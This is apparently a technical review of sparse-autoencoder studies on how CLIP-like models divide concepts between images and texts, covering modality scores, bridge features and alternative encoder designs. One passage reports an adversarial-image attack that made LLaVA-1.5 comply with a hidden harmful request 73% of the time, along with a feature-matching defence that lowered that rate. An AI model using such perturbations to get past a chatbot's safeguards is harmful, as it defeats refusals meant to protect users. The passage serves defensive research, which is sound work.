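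Sparse codes raise another problem, because the fraction is undefined when a feature is inactive on both the image and the text. If all 1,024 SAE features were used equally often, this would happen in at least 94% of pairs for each feature. Yan and colleagues remove features that never activate, but give no rule for pairs where one of the remaining features is inactive on both sides. Leaving those pairs out would preserve the differences between features, while counting them as 0.5 would pull almost every score towards 0.5.

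### What the thresholds decide

A feature is image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average score of all features, text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below, and shared otherwise. Yan and colleagues published histograms in 2025 and called shared features the majority. The 2026 paper gives the shares, computed on about 15,000 pairs (those for CLIP add up to 100.9% in the original):

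| Features | Text-dominant | Shared | Image-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.5% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| DeCLIP | 17.3% | 64.5% | 18.3% |
| CLIP+NCL | 12.1% | 73.9% | 14.0% |
| CLIP+SAE | 19.7% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

The thresholds depend on the scores themselves, so a "shared" feature is one whose score is close to the average, not necessarily one that is active for both modalities. If all scores were spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the rule would classify 42% of the features as image- or text-dominant, though every one of them is almost balanced. If 60% of the features scored 0.02 and 40% scored 0.98, the average would be 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.47, which would put the threshold for text-dominant features at −0.07. No score can be that low, so the rule would classify all the text-only features, 60% of the dictionary, as shared, even though no feature in the dictionary is shared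 between the modalities.

The SAE's 34% of shared features is therefore compatible with the conclusion of Papadimitriou and colleagues that "almost all concepts are single-modality concepts". The class sizes also suggest a similar pattern, if they follow the stated rule. If 45.9% of the scores are more than one standard deviation above the mean, the other 54.1% must average at least 0.85 standard deviations below it. The difference between these two groups accounts for at least 85% of the variance, so the scores must form two fairly tight clusters. The features labelled shared must also lie, on average, on the text side of the mean. The shares don't show where the clusters are, which could be near 0 and 1, as in a split dictionary, or at 0.4 and 0.6.

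The 82% for CLIP itself is a share of coordinates, nearly all of which are non-zero for every input, so it is weak evidence of how a sparse dictionary would divide the same embeddings. The comparison between the SAE and the NCL network is more interesting, because only the NCL loss favours features that respond to both an image and its caption. The NCL network's shared class is twice as large as the SAE's. However, this class lies in the middle of the score distribution and the thresholds are relative, so its larger size may reflect only a different shape of that distribution.

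In one of the 2026 tests, the class sizes do not fit the rule. For a larger CLIP model, Yan and colleagues list 426 image-dominant coordinates, 554 text-dominant ones and only 44 shared ones. If the first two groups lay more than one standard deviation from the mean on either side, the variance of the scores would have to be at least 18% larger than the square of that standard deviation, which is impossible. They must have sorted these coordinates differently, and the same paper still describes shared features as the majority.

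### Testing the classes

Yan and colleagues picked two features at random from each class and looked at the images and texts that activated them most. The examples fit the labels at least loosely. One image-dominant feature responded to repeating patterns and another to ocean-blue objects. One text-dominant feature responded to captions about happy couples and another to strong emotion, including "most terrifying thing I have ever seen". The shared features responded to people exercising or working and to outdoor scenery. Even the image-dominant features were not confined to images, since they also had related captions. The pattern feature's top texts, for example, included one about a seamless floral pattern.

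To check these classes systematically, they measured how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another, using a separate image model and random images as the baseline. They did the same for texts with a separate text model. If the classes are meaningful, the top images of image-dominant features should be more alike than those of text-dominant features, and the reverse should hold for texts. Both differences were positive for the SAE and the NCL network in 2025 and in 2026, and negative for CLIP's coordinates. But for the SAE, the advantage on images fell from 0.135 in 2025 to 0.005 in 2026, and the advantage on texts fell from 0.439 to 0.146.

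Other tests delete features and measure the damage. In the 2025 paper, Yan and colleagues used the SAE's features to classify people in images and captions as female or male:

| Input | Nothing removed | Image-dominant removed | Text-dominant removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 83.4% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 81.5% |
| Text | 70.9% | 70.9% | 63.9% | 69.9% |

The pattern is clear, but the design of the test may produce much of it. Image-dominant features activate more strongly on images by definition, so removing them from an image deletes more of its code than removing the same number of random features. A fairer comparison would remove equal amounts of activation. Differences were much smaller in the 2026 removal test, which used CLIP's coordinates to classify COCO images and texts. Removing image-dominant coordinates reduced accuracy on images by 2.6 percentage points,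 compared with 1.9 for random ones. Removing text-dominant coordinates reduced accuracy on texts by 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for random ones.

Two further experiments tested what content each class of features carries when the input is an image. Yan and colleagues altered a harmless landscape picture until its embedding resembled that of an image with a harmful request written on it. They then gave the picture and the request to LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that accepts images, which complied 73% of the time. As a defence, they altered the picture again so that some of its features matched those of a harmless image. Compliance fell to 25% when they matched text-dominant features, 35% for shared features, 54% for a random group and 63% for image-dominant features. All of these activations came from images, so the text-dominant features carried a large part of the hidden request. However, the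 request was originally written text, which may have favoured those features.

In the other experiment, which used a picture without writing, Yan and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, to generate an animal and blended in selected features from a picture of a horse. Image-dominant features transferred background texture and colour, and distorted the result at high strength. Text-dominant features made the animal look more like a horse but did not transfer the background. The evidence is a few generated pictures, but features that represented only the wording of captions could not have transferred a horse from one picture to another.

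## April 2025: Most features respond to one modality

In April 2025, Papadimitriou and colleagues published the full distribution of scores for larger dictionaries, which avoided the relative thresholds of Yan and colleagues. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 4,096 features on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions, with separate dictionaries for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. SigLIP2 adds several training objectives to SigLIP's, and AIMv2 is an Apple model whose image encoder learned by predicting pieces of images and captions in sequence.

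### The modality score

For each feature, Papadimitriou and colleagues average the activation over images and over texts separately. The modality score is the share that comes from images:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

A score of 1 means the feature activates only for images, 0 means it activates only for texts, and 0.5 means it activates equally for both. Because images and texts are averaged separately, having more captions than photographs does not by itself change the score.

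This score can differ from the pair-by-pair average of Yan and colleagues. For example, in a set of four photographs with captions, a feature might activate at 0.9 on the first photograph, at 0.1 on the captions of the other three, and on nothing else. Its average activation is 0.225 for images and 0.075 for texts, so its modality score is 0.75. The pair-by-pair average is 0.25, because the image share is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the other three.

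Dhimoïla and colleagues later used the same ratio with squared activations, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. They count features above 0.95 or below 0.05 as unimodal. A feature that activates equally often for images and texts, but 4.5 times as strongly for images, scores 0.82 by the original formula and 0.95 by the squared one, which puts it right at the threshold for "image-only". Counts of unimodal features from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

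In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its energy, the middle group nearly vanished, and almost all of the energy lay on features that were active for only one modality. They published these results as histograms, without percentages or a threshold for calling a feature unimodal, so the findings can't be stated more precisely than "most features" and "almost all of the energy."

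The weighted histogram almost entirely reflects the 512 features that hold about 99% of the energy, while the other 3,584 features make up seven-eighths of the unweighted one. The scores of rarely active features are less reliable, because if a feature activates on only three inputs, there is a one-in-four chance that all three are from the same modality, even if images and texts are equally likely to activate it. But the split is sharper among the high-energy features, whose scores aren't affected by this kind of chance.

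Weighting by energy has its own bias, because some activation is needed just to represent the modality gap. In the earlier model, where an image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8u) and its caption (−0.6, 0.8u), a dictionary could reconstruct both with one image feature, one text feature and a shared feature for each concept. Every concept would be bimodal, but the two modality features would still hold 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the energy. Some of the energy at 0 and 1 therefore follows from the gap alone. However, "almost all" is well above 43%, and the strong features include ones for content, such as "red" and "two women", so the split affects concepts too.

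Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, call the result a split dictionary, which they formally define as one where no image ever shares an active feature with any text. The dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues only come close to this, because of the group of features that score around 0.5. The score does not guarantee such a split. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, applied the same score to a CLIP model trained to produce sparse embeddings and found mostly bimodal features.

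### Which features return after retraining

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and another random seed can lead to another dictionary. If the unimodal features changed with every seed, they would be weak evidence about CLIP. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries with five seeds and compared them in pairs. For two dictionaries with m features each, they looked for the one-to-one matching P with the highest average cosine similarity:

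$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{P}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\cdot d'_{P(i)}$$

The result is 1 if both dictionaries contain the same directions, in any order. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best matching without trying every possible one.

Stability was only 0.16 for all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 features with the most energy in each run. A value of 0.16 is close to chance. In a 512-dimensional space, the best matching between two sets of 4,096 random directions averages roughly 0.15, because every direction has thousands of possible matches. The two published values are slightly inconsistent, since an eighth of the features at 0.92 and the rest at chance should give about 0.24 overall. The two calculations may have differed in some detail, but this does not change the finding that the strong features recur across runs and the rare ones mostly do not.

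Some of the rare features respond to coherent subjects, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, so they are not necessarily noise, but very few embeddings activate them. If each embedding activates about 20 features, 600,000 embeddings produce 12 million activations. One percent of the energy then corresponds to 120,000 activations of average strength, or about 33 for each of the 3,584 weak features. A feature for yaks reduces the total reconstruction error so little that another training run can learn a different feature in its place and reach about the same error.

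Dictionaries for language models also depend on the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B reappeared with other seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at equal sparsity. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' measurements on CLIP, ReLU dictionaries also varied less, with an average distance between dictionaries from different seeds of 0.07, compared with 0.31 for TopK and 0.33 for BatchTopK.

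*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds an explanation from language models, where stable features also account for most of the reconstruction. The unstable features differ individually from run to run, but together they span lower-dimensional subspaces that recur. Two runs may therefore describe the same subspace along different axes. If this also holds for CLIP, a rare feature's modality score depends partly on which axes were learned in that run. This is another reason to trust the scores of strong features more.

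Papadimitriou and colleagues also trained dictionaries on seven mixtures of data, from five images for every text to five texts for every image. Increasing a modality's share of the mixture produced more features for that modality. The strongest features hardly changed, keeping their modality and staying in similar places on a two-dimensional map of the directions. This evidence comes from looking at maps that distort distances, but it makes it unlikely that the strong features are unimodal just because one modality was more common in training.

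Neither test can separate CLIP's contribution from the method's. All of these dictionaries used the same sparsity step and training objective, so a bias in the method would appear with every seed and every mixture. Dhimoïla and colleagues point out more generally that a dictionary can be stable without representing the true concepts.

### Directions that barely separate images from texts

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether each unimodal feature merely labels its modality. If so, its direction would run along the difference between images and texts and carry no information about what a picture shows. They projected all embeddings onto each feature's direction and measured how well the resulting numbers separated images from texts. Dhimoïla and colleagues, who repeated the test, specify that they subtract the overall average from the embeddings, take the dot product with the direction,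 and predict one modality if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. An accuracy of 100% means that the direction separates the modalities perfectly, and 50% is chance.

Many features were excellent classifiers of modality, especially those with very high energy. But a substantial number performed close to chance, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2, and these accounted for a significant part of the energy. Their directions are nearly at right angles to the directions that separate images from texts, even though nearly every strong feature activates for only one of the two. In the abstract for the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, where they published the study, Papadimitriou and colleagues go further and write that the directions "do not function as good modality classifiers". That is true of many features, but their histograms show that many of the strongest classify modality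 well.

How close to a right angle must a direction be to score near chance? Suppose that the dot products with a direction follow a normal distribution in each modality, with the same spread σ, and that the two averages are δ apart. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The distance δ is the length of the mean difference Δ, which is 0.82 for CLIP on COCO, times the cosine of the angle between Δ and the direction. With a spread of 0.05, a direction at 80 degrees to Δ would classify 92% of embeddings correctly, one at 87 degrees 67%, and one at 89 degrees 56%. The test is thus quite sensitive, and an accuracy near 50% does show that a feature is no mere label for modality.

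It is weaker evidence for Papadimitriou and colleagues' inference that these features carry meaning shared by images and texts. In 512 dimensions, nearly all directions are close to a right angle with Δ. A random direction is typically two or three degrees away from a right angle, which in the same example gives an accuracy between 60% and 65%. A feature can also be at a right angle to Δ and still concern images alone. For example, photographs differ in how blurred they are, but captions rarely mention it. A direction for blur would vary among images and stay nearly constant among texts. If the image and text averages along that direction happened to agree, it would be a poor classifier of modality, and it would not help to match a photograph with its caption either.

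### How a cutoff can make a feature unimodal

Papadimitriou and colleagues explain the puzzle by the sparsity step, which can drop a feature for one modality only, as it dropped the beach feature for the caption in the toy dictionary. A trained BatchTopK dictionary keeps a feature only if its score exceeds a fixed cutoff. Bussmann and colleagues set this cutoff by taking the smallest score that survived selection in each batch and averaging it over a number of batches. Only a few of the thousands of features can be active at a time, so the cutoff lies far out in the upper tail of most features' scores. There, a small difference between a feature's image and text scores makes it pass the cutoff far more often for one modality than for the other.

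Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate this with one feature of a real dictionary. Its raw scores for images and texts overlap so much that it is a poor classifier of modality, but only texts score high enough to activate it.

The size of the effect depends on how the two distributions differ. The following example uses normal distributions and a cutoff of 0.24:

| Raw scores of images (average ± spread) | Raw scores of texts (average ± spread) | Accuracy as classifier | Active per 100,000 images | Active per 100,000 texts | Share of activations from texts |
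|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 69% | 3 | 135 | 98% |
| 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 55% | 58 | 135 | 70% |
| 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 50% | 3 | 135 | 98% |

In the first row, the averages are one standard deviation apart. The direction misclassifies almost a third of all embeddings, yet 98% of the feature's activations come from texts, and its modality score is about 0.02. The feature becomes more one-sided as the cutoff gets stricter. With a looser cutoff of 0.16, 87% of its activations would come from texts.

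The second row has a much smaller shift, which brings the accuracy close to chance, but the feature is no longer unimodal. A slight difference in averages is therefore not enough to explain features that classify modality at near chance yet activate almost entirely on one modality. The third row has equal averages but unequal spreads. The accuracy is exactly 50%, yet texts still supply 98% of the activations. Whether a feature is unimodal depends on how many inputs from each modality lie far out in the tail, which the classifier test does not measure.

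Unequal spreads are quite plausible in CLIP, since Schrodi and colleagues had already found coordinates of the embedding that vary strongly within one modality and hardly at all within the other. The first and third rows produce the same modality score, but it should be interpreted differently in each. In the first row, images and texts may carry the same information along the direction, but this is obscured when the dictionary deletes the lower scores. In the third row, CLIP itself represents more variation for texts than for images, and the dictionary exaggerates this real difference.

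The encoder can also produce the same result. The classifier test uses a feature's decoder direction, but whether the feature activates depends on its row in the encoder matrix W, and training can make the two differ. Suppose the decoder direction is orthogonal to Δ, and the encoder row is that direction plus 0.1 times the unit vector along Δ. This tilt of about six degrees puts the average image score 0.082 above the average text score, a difference of two standard deviations in the example. The feature would activate almost only for images, although its decoder direction would classify images and texts no better than chance.

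Training can also reinforce a small initial difference. In a TopK or BatchTopK dictionary, the reconstruction error on an input adjusts only the features that are active on that input. Once a surfing feature activates mainly for captions, captions shape its direction. The dictionary must still reconstruct photographs of surfers, so another feature can specialise in them. The dictionary then has two surfing features, and lowering the cutoff would not merge them.

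Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that the sparsity step is the likely cause, but they did not test this on the whole dictionary. One test would be to lower the cutoff in a finished dictionary and count how many features become bimodal. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give a competing explanation in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They argue that the same concept has different directions in image and text embeddings, so an accurate dictionary needs two features for it.

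### Bridges between features

If photographs and captions activate different features, how can their embeddings be similar? Different features can still have similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for pairs of features that overlap in direction and also activate together, one on an image and the other on the matching text. They collect the results in the bridge matrix B, which has one entry for every ordered pair of features:

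$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is the product of the two features' activations, averaged over matching image-text pairs. It is large if feature i tends to be active on an image when feature j is active on its caption. The second factor is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions. The bridge score is the product of these factors, so it is high only if both are high.

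Take an image feature for surfboards and a text feature for surfing, with a cosine similarity of 0.4, and a dataset of four pairs:

| Pair | Surfboard feature on the image | Surfing feature on the caption | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer on a wave | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Surfer on a beach | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleeping dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is 0.175, so the bridge score is 0.175 × 0.4 = 0.07. Swapping the two features gives a score of 0, because the surfing feature never activates on images and the surfboard feature never activates on captions. Each feature's score with itself is also 0, because it activates on only one modality.

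A bridge in this sense is a pair of features, usually both unimodal, whereas a bimodal feature is a single feature that activates for both images and texts. Bimodal features appear on the diagonal of the matrix, where i and j are the same and the cosine is 1. Kaushik and colleagues draw this distinction when they introduce a score for single features, which is zero for any feature that never activates for both modalities. The surfboard feature would score zero but could still have many strong bridges.

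In the real dictionaries, bridges often connect one feature with many. An image feature for surfboards links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. A text feature for bananas links to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces, even though text and image features lie far apart on the two-dimensional map. Other bridges concern black-and-white photographs, wooden surfaces, or people holding umbrellas. Papadimitriou and colleagues released an interactive tool, VLM-Explore, for looking up such connections.

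The examples also show that short labels can be misleading. The captions under the label "cat sitting" include "A dog sitting down on a chair staring," so the text feature seems to respond to any animal sitting on a chair. If images and captions divide up the same subject differently, we would expect one feature to link to many. A photograph of a banana shows a particular banana in a particular place, while the word "banana" specifies neither.

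### Whether the bridges do the matching

Part of the argument follows from arithmetic. The reconstructions in this study are sums of directions without an offset, so the dot product of a reconstructed image and a reconstructed text is a sum over all pairs of active features. Averaged over matching pairs, it equals the sum of all entries in the bridge matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}\big]=\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}$$

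If an image and its caption share no active feature, as is always the case when every feature responds to only one modality, any similarity between their reconstructions has to come from bridges between different features with overlapping directions. Comparing their sparse codes would fail, because two codes with no common active feature have a dot product of zero, however similar the embeddings are.

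The similarity between an image and its caption could come from hundreds of overlaps that are each too weak to look meaningful, rather than from a few meaningful pairs like surfboards and surfing. With 20 active features on each side, an image and its caption have 400 pairs of features between them. If all activations are 0.2 and the average cosine similarity is only 0.02, these pairs add up to a dot product of 0.32, which is more than the typical similarity of an image and its caption in CLIP. The examples in the tool are the strongest connections, and Papadimitriou and colleagues do not report how much of the total similarity comes from them.

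Average similarity is also different from matching, which requires the right caption to be more similar than the wrong ones. In the surfing example, the average product over all 16 combinations of an image and a caption is 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875. Multiplied by the cosine similarity, this gives 0.035, so half of the bridge score of 0.07 would remain if the captions were shuffled. Now take an image feature that activates at 0.5 on every image and a text feature that activates at 0.5 on every text, again with a cosine similarity of 0.4. Their bridge score is 0.1, higher than that of the surfing pair, but they add the same amount to every combination and cannot help to find the right caption. Subtracting the shuffled average from the first factor would remove this error:

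$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\Big)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

With this correction, the surfing pair scores 0.035 and the constant pair 0.

Co-activation is still a correlation after the correction, and much of it comes from the data. People write captions about surfing under photographs of surfers, so an image feature for surfboards and a text feature for surfing would activate together even if they came from two models never trained to match images with text. Both would also activate with features for waves, beaches and wetsuits. Only the second factor, the similarity of the directions, depends on how CLIP arranges images and texts in a common space. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that strongly co-active features often have similar directions, which is the more informative half of their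 result.

Papadimitriou and colleagues removed no features, so they did not show that these pairs are responsible for matching. One could test this by deleting the surfboard feature from all images and counting how many surfing captions no longer match their photographs, then doing the same with an equally strong feature that has no bridges. If both deletions caused the same number of lost matches, the bridge score would be a poor guide to which features matter.

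Dhimoïla and colleagues, who argue that bimodal features carry the matching, later deleted all unimodal features from two BatchTopK dictionaries for CLIP. The smaller one had 4,096 features, as in the original study, but came from web images and captions instead of COCO. They also computed how much of the total bridge score belonged to pairs in which both features are unimodal. They report this as a ratio, which converts to the shares below:

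| BatchTopK dictionary for CLIP | Share of the bridge total between two unimodal features | Drop in recall@1 after deleting all unimodal features |
|---|---|---|
| 8 features per dimension, about 20 active | 51% | 0.05 |
| 64 features per dimension, about 50 active | 27% | 0.089 |

In the smaller dictionary, pairs of unimodal features supply half of the bridge total, but deleting those features makes retrieval only slightly worse. In the larger one, they supply about a quarter, but deleting them harms retrieval more. The bridge total is therefore a poor measure of how much retrieval depends on unimodal features. Retrieval gets worse in both cases, so some unimodal features in these standard dictionaries do help to match images with texts. But most of the matching survives without them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works mainly through bridges between unimodal features.

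## June 2025 to February 2026: Dictionaries with a different encoder or decoder

The dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues use an encoder that scores all features at once with a single matrix, and they give each feature one direction for both images and texts. If the split came from CLIP alone, changing these two design choices should make little difference. Three groups changed one or both of them between June 2025 and February 2026.

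### Choosing features one at a time

Matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993 for signal processing, keeps the single decoder and replaces the encoder. It picks the feature that fits the embedding best, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, which is called the residual. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a sparse autoencoder around this procedure. The residual starts as the embedding itself, $r_0=x$, and step t computes

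$$i_t=\arg\max_i\; d_i\cdot r_{t-1},\qquad z_{i_t}=d_{i_t}\cdot r_{t-1},\qquad r_t=r_{t-1}-z_{i_t}d_{i_t}$$

The number of steps limits the number of active features. Since each direction has length one, subtracting a feature leaves a residual perpendicular to it and reduces the residual's squared length by the square of the activation. An extra step therefore never increases the error.

A small example shows how this could expose shared content. Suppose the first coordinate represents the modality, the second dogs and the third indoor scenes. A photograph of a dog outdoors has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and its caption has (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which exaggerates the gap to keep the numbers simple. The dictionary has five features:

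| Feature | Direction | Score for the photograph, step 1 | Score for the photograph, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in general | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Captions in general | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.80 | 0 |
| Dogs | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Indoor photographs | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Captions about indoor scenes | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.64 | 0 |

TopK with k = 2 uses the scores from step 1 and keeps the two photograph features. The indoor feature scores 0.64 only because the input is a photograph. Matching pursuit also starts with "photographs in general", but subtracting it leaves the residual (0, 0.6, 0). The indoor feature's score drops to zero, so matching pursuit next chooses the dog feature, which completes the reconstruction. Likewise, for the caption, TopK keeps the two caption features, while matching pursuit chooses "captions in general" and then the dog feature. The dog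 feature is therefore active on both inputs with matching pursuit and on neither with TopK.

An ordinary SAE could learn to avoid this mistake by making the encoder row for indoor photographs orthogonal to the modality direction. Matching pursuit makes this correction automatically.

Costa and colleagues designed their SAE for hierarchies in which general and specific concepts have directions at right angles. They tested it on artificial data with 20 concepts, some of which could appear only with a parent concept. ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries partly merged the specific concepts with their parents. Matching pursuit recovered the true directions when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, but did worse at 0.6 and 0.9. In CLIP, "photograph" could be the parent and "dog" the child. The analogy is loose, though, because "dog" would have two parents, one for each modality, and every child in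 the artificial data had only one.

### Modality scores under matching pursuit

Costa and colleagues compared SAE types on real embeddings by training each type on about 100,000 COCO images and 500,000 captions, separately for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. All dictionaries had 25 features per embedding dimension and a target of five active features per embedding. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error, and the loss had no term that encouraged shared features between an image and its caption.

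With standard SAE types such as TopK and BatchTopK, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1, as in the earlier study. With matching pursuit, the distribution was much flatter, and many features scored near 0.5. This held for all four models. Costa and colleagues published histograms without percentages, so the direction of the change is clear but its size is hard to state. Every SAE type used the same embeddings, so the share of unimodal features depends at least partly on the SAE type.

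Because COCO has about five captions per image, Costa and colleagues multiplied the energy of texts by 1/5. If they applied this factor to the averages in the modality score, which need no correction, a perfectly balanced feature would score 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. They also normalised each modality separately and found the same overall patterns, so this factor probably did not cause the difference between the SAE types.

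The contrast might be smaller with 20 or 50 active features instead of five, since a stricter selection made a feature more one-sided in the earlier example with a cutoff. The histograms also count every feature equally, regardless of its energy. If the first steps mostly remove what distinguishes photographs from captions, a few unimodal features could hold much of the energy while hundreds of weaker ones score near 0.5.

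Costa and colleagues hypothesize that modality comes first and shared content later, which one could test by computing modality scores separately for each step. A feature could also score near 0.5 without representing a shared concept. Late in the procedure the residual is short, and a feature may help correct small reconstruction errors for both photographs of kitchens and captions about football. To see how often this happens, one could apply the same random rotation to all text embeddings before training. This preserves the texts' positions relative to one another but destroys any direction they share with images, so features that still scored near 0.5 would not be evidence of shared concepts.

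A later comparison on CLIP by Dhimoïla and colleagues gives a reason for caution, because pairs of unimodal features supplied 75% of the bridge total with plain matching pursuit, against 51% with BatchTopK. They also point out that matching pursuit can learn near-duplicates of a feature without an added penalty. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, subtracting the first with an activation of 0.8 lowers the second's score by 0.72, so the encoder rarely selects both for the same code. Such a dictionary can therefore hold one dog direction fitted to photographs and a slightly different one fitted to captions.

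Matching pursuit assumes that a concept has the same direction in both modalities once the encoder has removed the stronger features. Images and texts do not have to use that direction, so the flatter distribution is some evidence that CLIP has directions useful for reconstructing both. The scores alone cannot show that those directions represent the same thing in both.

### One encoder and two decoders

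With a single decoder, the sparse code tends to store the modality, because the decoder needs different codes to reconstruct a photograph and its caption in their separate regions of the sphere. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes this need by giving each modality its own decoder. A dog feature then has one direction for images and another for texts. In the earlier model, with an image at (0.6, 0.8u) and its caption at (−0.6, 0.8u), the image decoder can add 0.6 to the modality coordinate and the text decoder can subtract 0.6, so both embeddings can have the same code.

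They kept one encoder for both modalities but based its activations on distance. Each feature has a weight vector w, and the closer an embedding lies to w, the more strongly the feature activates. Shen and colleagues justify this with the triangle inequality, which limits how much the distances from an image x and a text y to the same w can differ:

$$\big|\,\|x-w\|-\|y-w\|\,\big|\le\|x-y\|$$

For CLIP the guarantee is weak. A matching image and text with a cosine of 0.28 are 1.2 apart, so the two distances may differ by up to 1.2, and the largest possible distance is only 2. If the weight vectors also have length one, the nearest ones are those with the highest cosine. Using distance then changes how strongly features activate and how they are learned, but not which features a given set of weights would select.

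Shen and colleagues trained VL-SAE on embeddings of image-text pairs from CC3M, using four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They split the three million pairs 4:1 into training and test data. The loss is the sum of the image and text reconstruction errors, with no term for agreement between the two modalities. The dictionaries have eight features per embedding dimension and normally 256 active features, far more than the 5 to 50 in the other CLIP dictionaries described so far.

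To measure agreement, they collected the images and texts that activate each feature most, embedded them with a large OpenCLIP model, and averaged each group. The cosine between a feature's average image and its average text is its intra-similarity, which should be high. The inter-similarity compares the average image of one feature with the average text of another, and should be low. Adding the design changes one after another gave these results for the largest OpenCLIP model:

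| Version | Intra-similarity | Inter-similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.189 | 0.169 | 0.020 |
| Encoder based on cosine | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| Encoder based on distance | 0.202 | 0.136 | 0.066 |
| Distance encoder and two decoders | 0.213 | 0.115 | 0.099 |

The modality gap keeps all of these cosines low, so the difference is more informative. It grew fivefold, with a little more than half of the growth coming from the encoder and the rest from the second decoder. Ten people also judged 100 features from each of three designs, choosing the best of three at a time. They chose VL-SAE 65.9% of the time, a standard shared SAE 33.5%, and two separate SAEs 0.6%. The low score for separate SAEs is unsurprising, since feature 17 of an image dictionary has no link to feature 17 of a text dictionary unless someone matches them after training, as Lee and colleagues later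 did.

These measurements do not show how many features are unimodal. A feature that activates at 0.9 on photographs of dogs and at 0.01 on captions about dogs would have a modality score of 0.99, but it can still have a high intra-similarity because the calculation uses only the top examples from each modality.

An image classification test gives indirect evidence that the codes overlap. Shen and colleagues scored each class by the usual cosine between the embeddings of the image and the class description, plus a weighted cosine between their sparse codes. In a fully split dictionary, the second term would always be zero and could not change any prediction. Average accuracy on 14 datasets rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points when they chose the best weight for each dataset. With a fixed weight of 0.1, which is the fairer test, it rose by 0.2 points for one model and 0.3 for another. The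 images and class descriptions therefore share some active features that carry information about the class, but these features add little to what the embeddings already provide.

VL-SAE assumes that a single weight vector can detect a concept in both modalities, but not that the concept has the same direction in both. This makes shared activation easy to achieve and less meaningful. Because the two decoders are independent, one feature could stand for dogs in images and poetry in texts without increasing the loss, provided the encoder activated it on both. The more interesting result is that the images and texts that activate a feature most agree in meaning, because the loss does not require this.

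An experiment on LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the architecture produces this agreement only when matching images and texts already have similar vectors. CLIP's contrastive training makes these vectors similar, but they are not similar inside LLaVA-1.5, so Shen and colleagues first trained an additional autoencoder with a contrastive loss to align them. With this step, the difference between intra- and inter-similarity was 0.043. Without it, the same distance encoder and two decoders reached only 0.005, less than the 0.018 of a standard SAE.

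### Reserving features for each modality

*LUCID-SAE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) went further and fixed in advance which features the modalities may share. Its dictionary has 1,536 shared features and 4,608 private ones for each modality. For each input, the encoder keeps up to 16 shared and 32 private features. Counting image and text private features separately, 86% of the dictionary is unimodal by design, so we could not use its modality scores to learn how CLIP-like models divide their concepts.

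LUCID-SAE also differs from the other studies in its inputs, which are the vectors that SigLIP computes for individual image patches and caption tokens (words or parts of words) before combining them into an embedding. The main text lists COCO and CC3M as the training data, but the appendix mentions only the 118,000 image-caption pairs of COCO's training set.

Each modality has its own encoder and its own decoder. In its architecture, a shared feature is therefore just an image feature and a text feature with the same number, and any common meaning has to come from the loss, which has three parts:

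- Self-reconstruction compares each patch or token with its reconstruction from its own shared and private features.
- Alignment averages the shared codes of all patches, passes the result through the text decoder, and compares it with the average of the caption's token vectors. The same happens in the other direction.
- Cross-reconstruction rebuilds individual patches from the shared codes of tokens, and tokens from those of patches.

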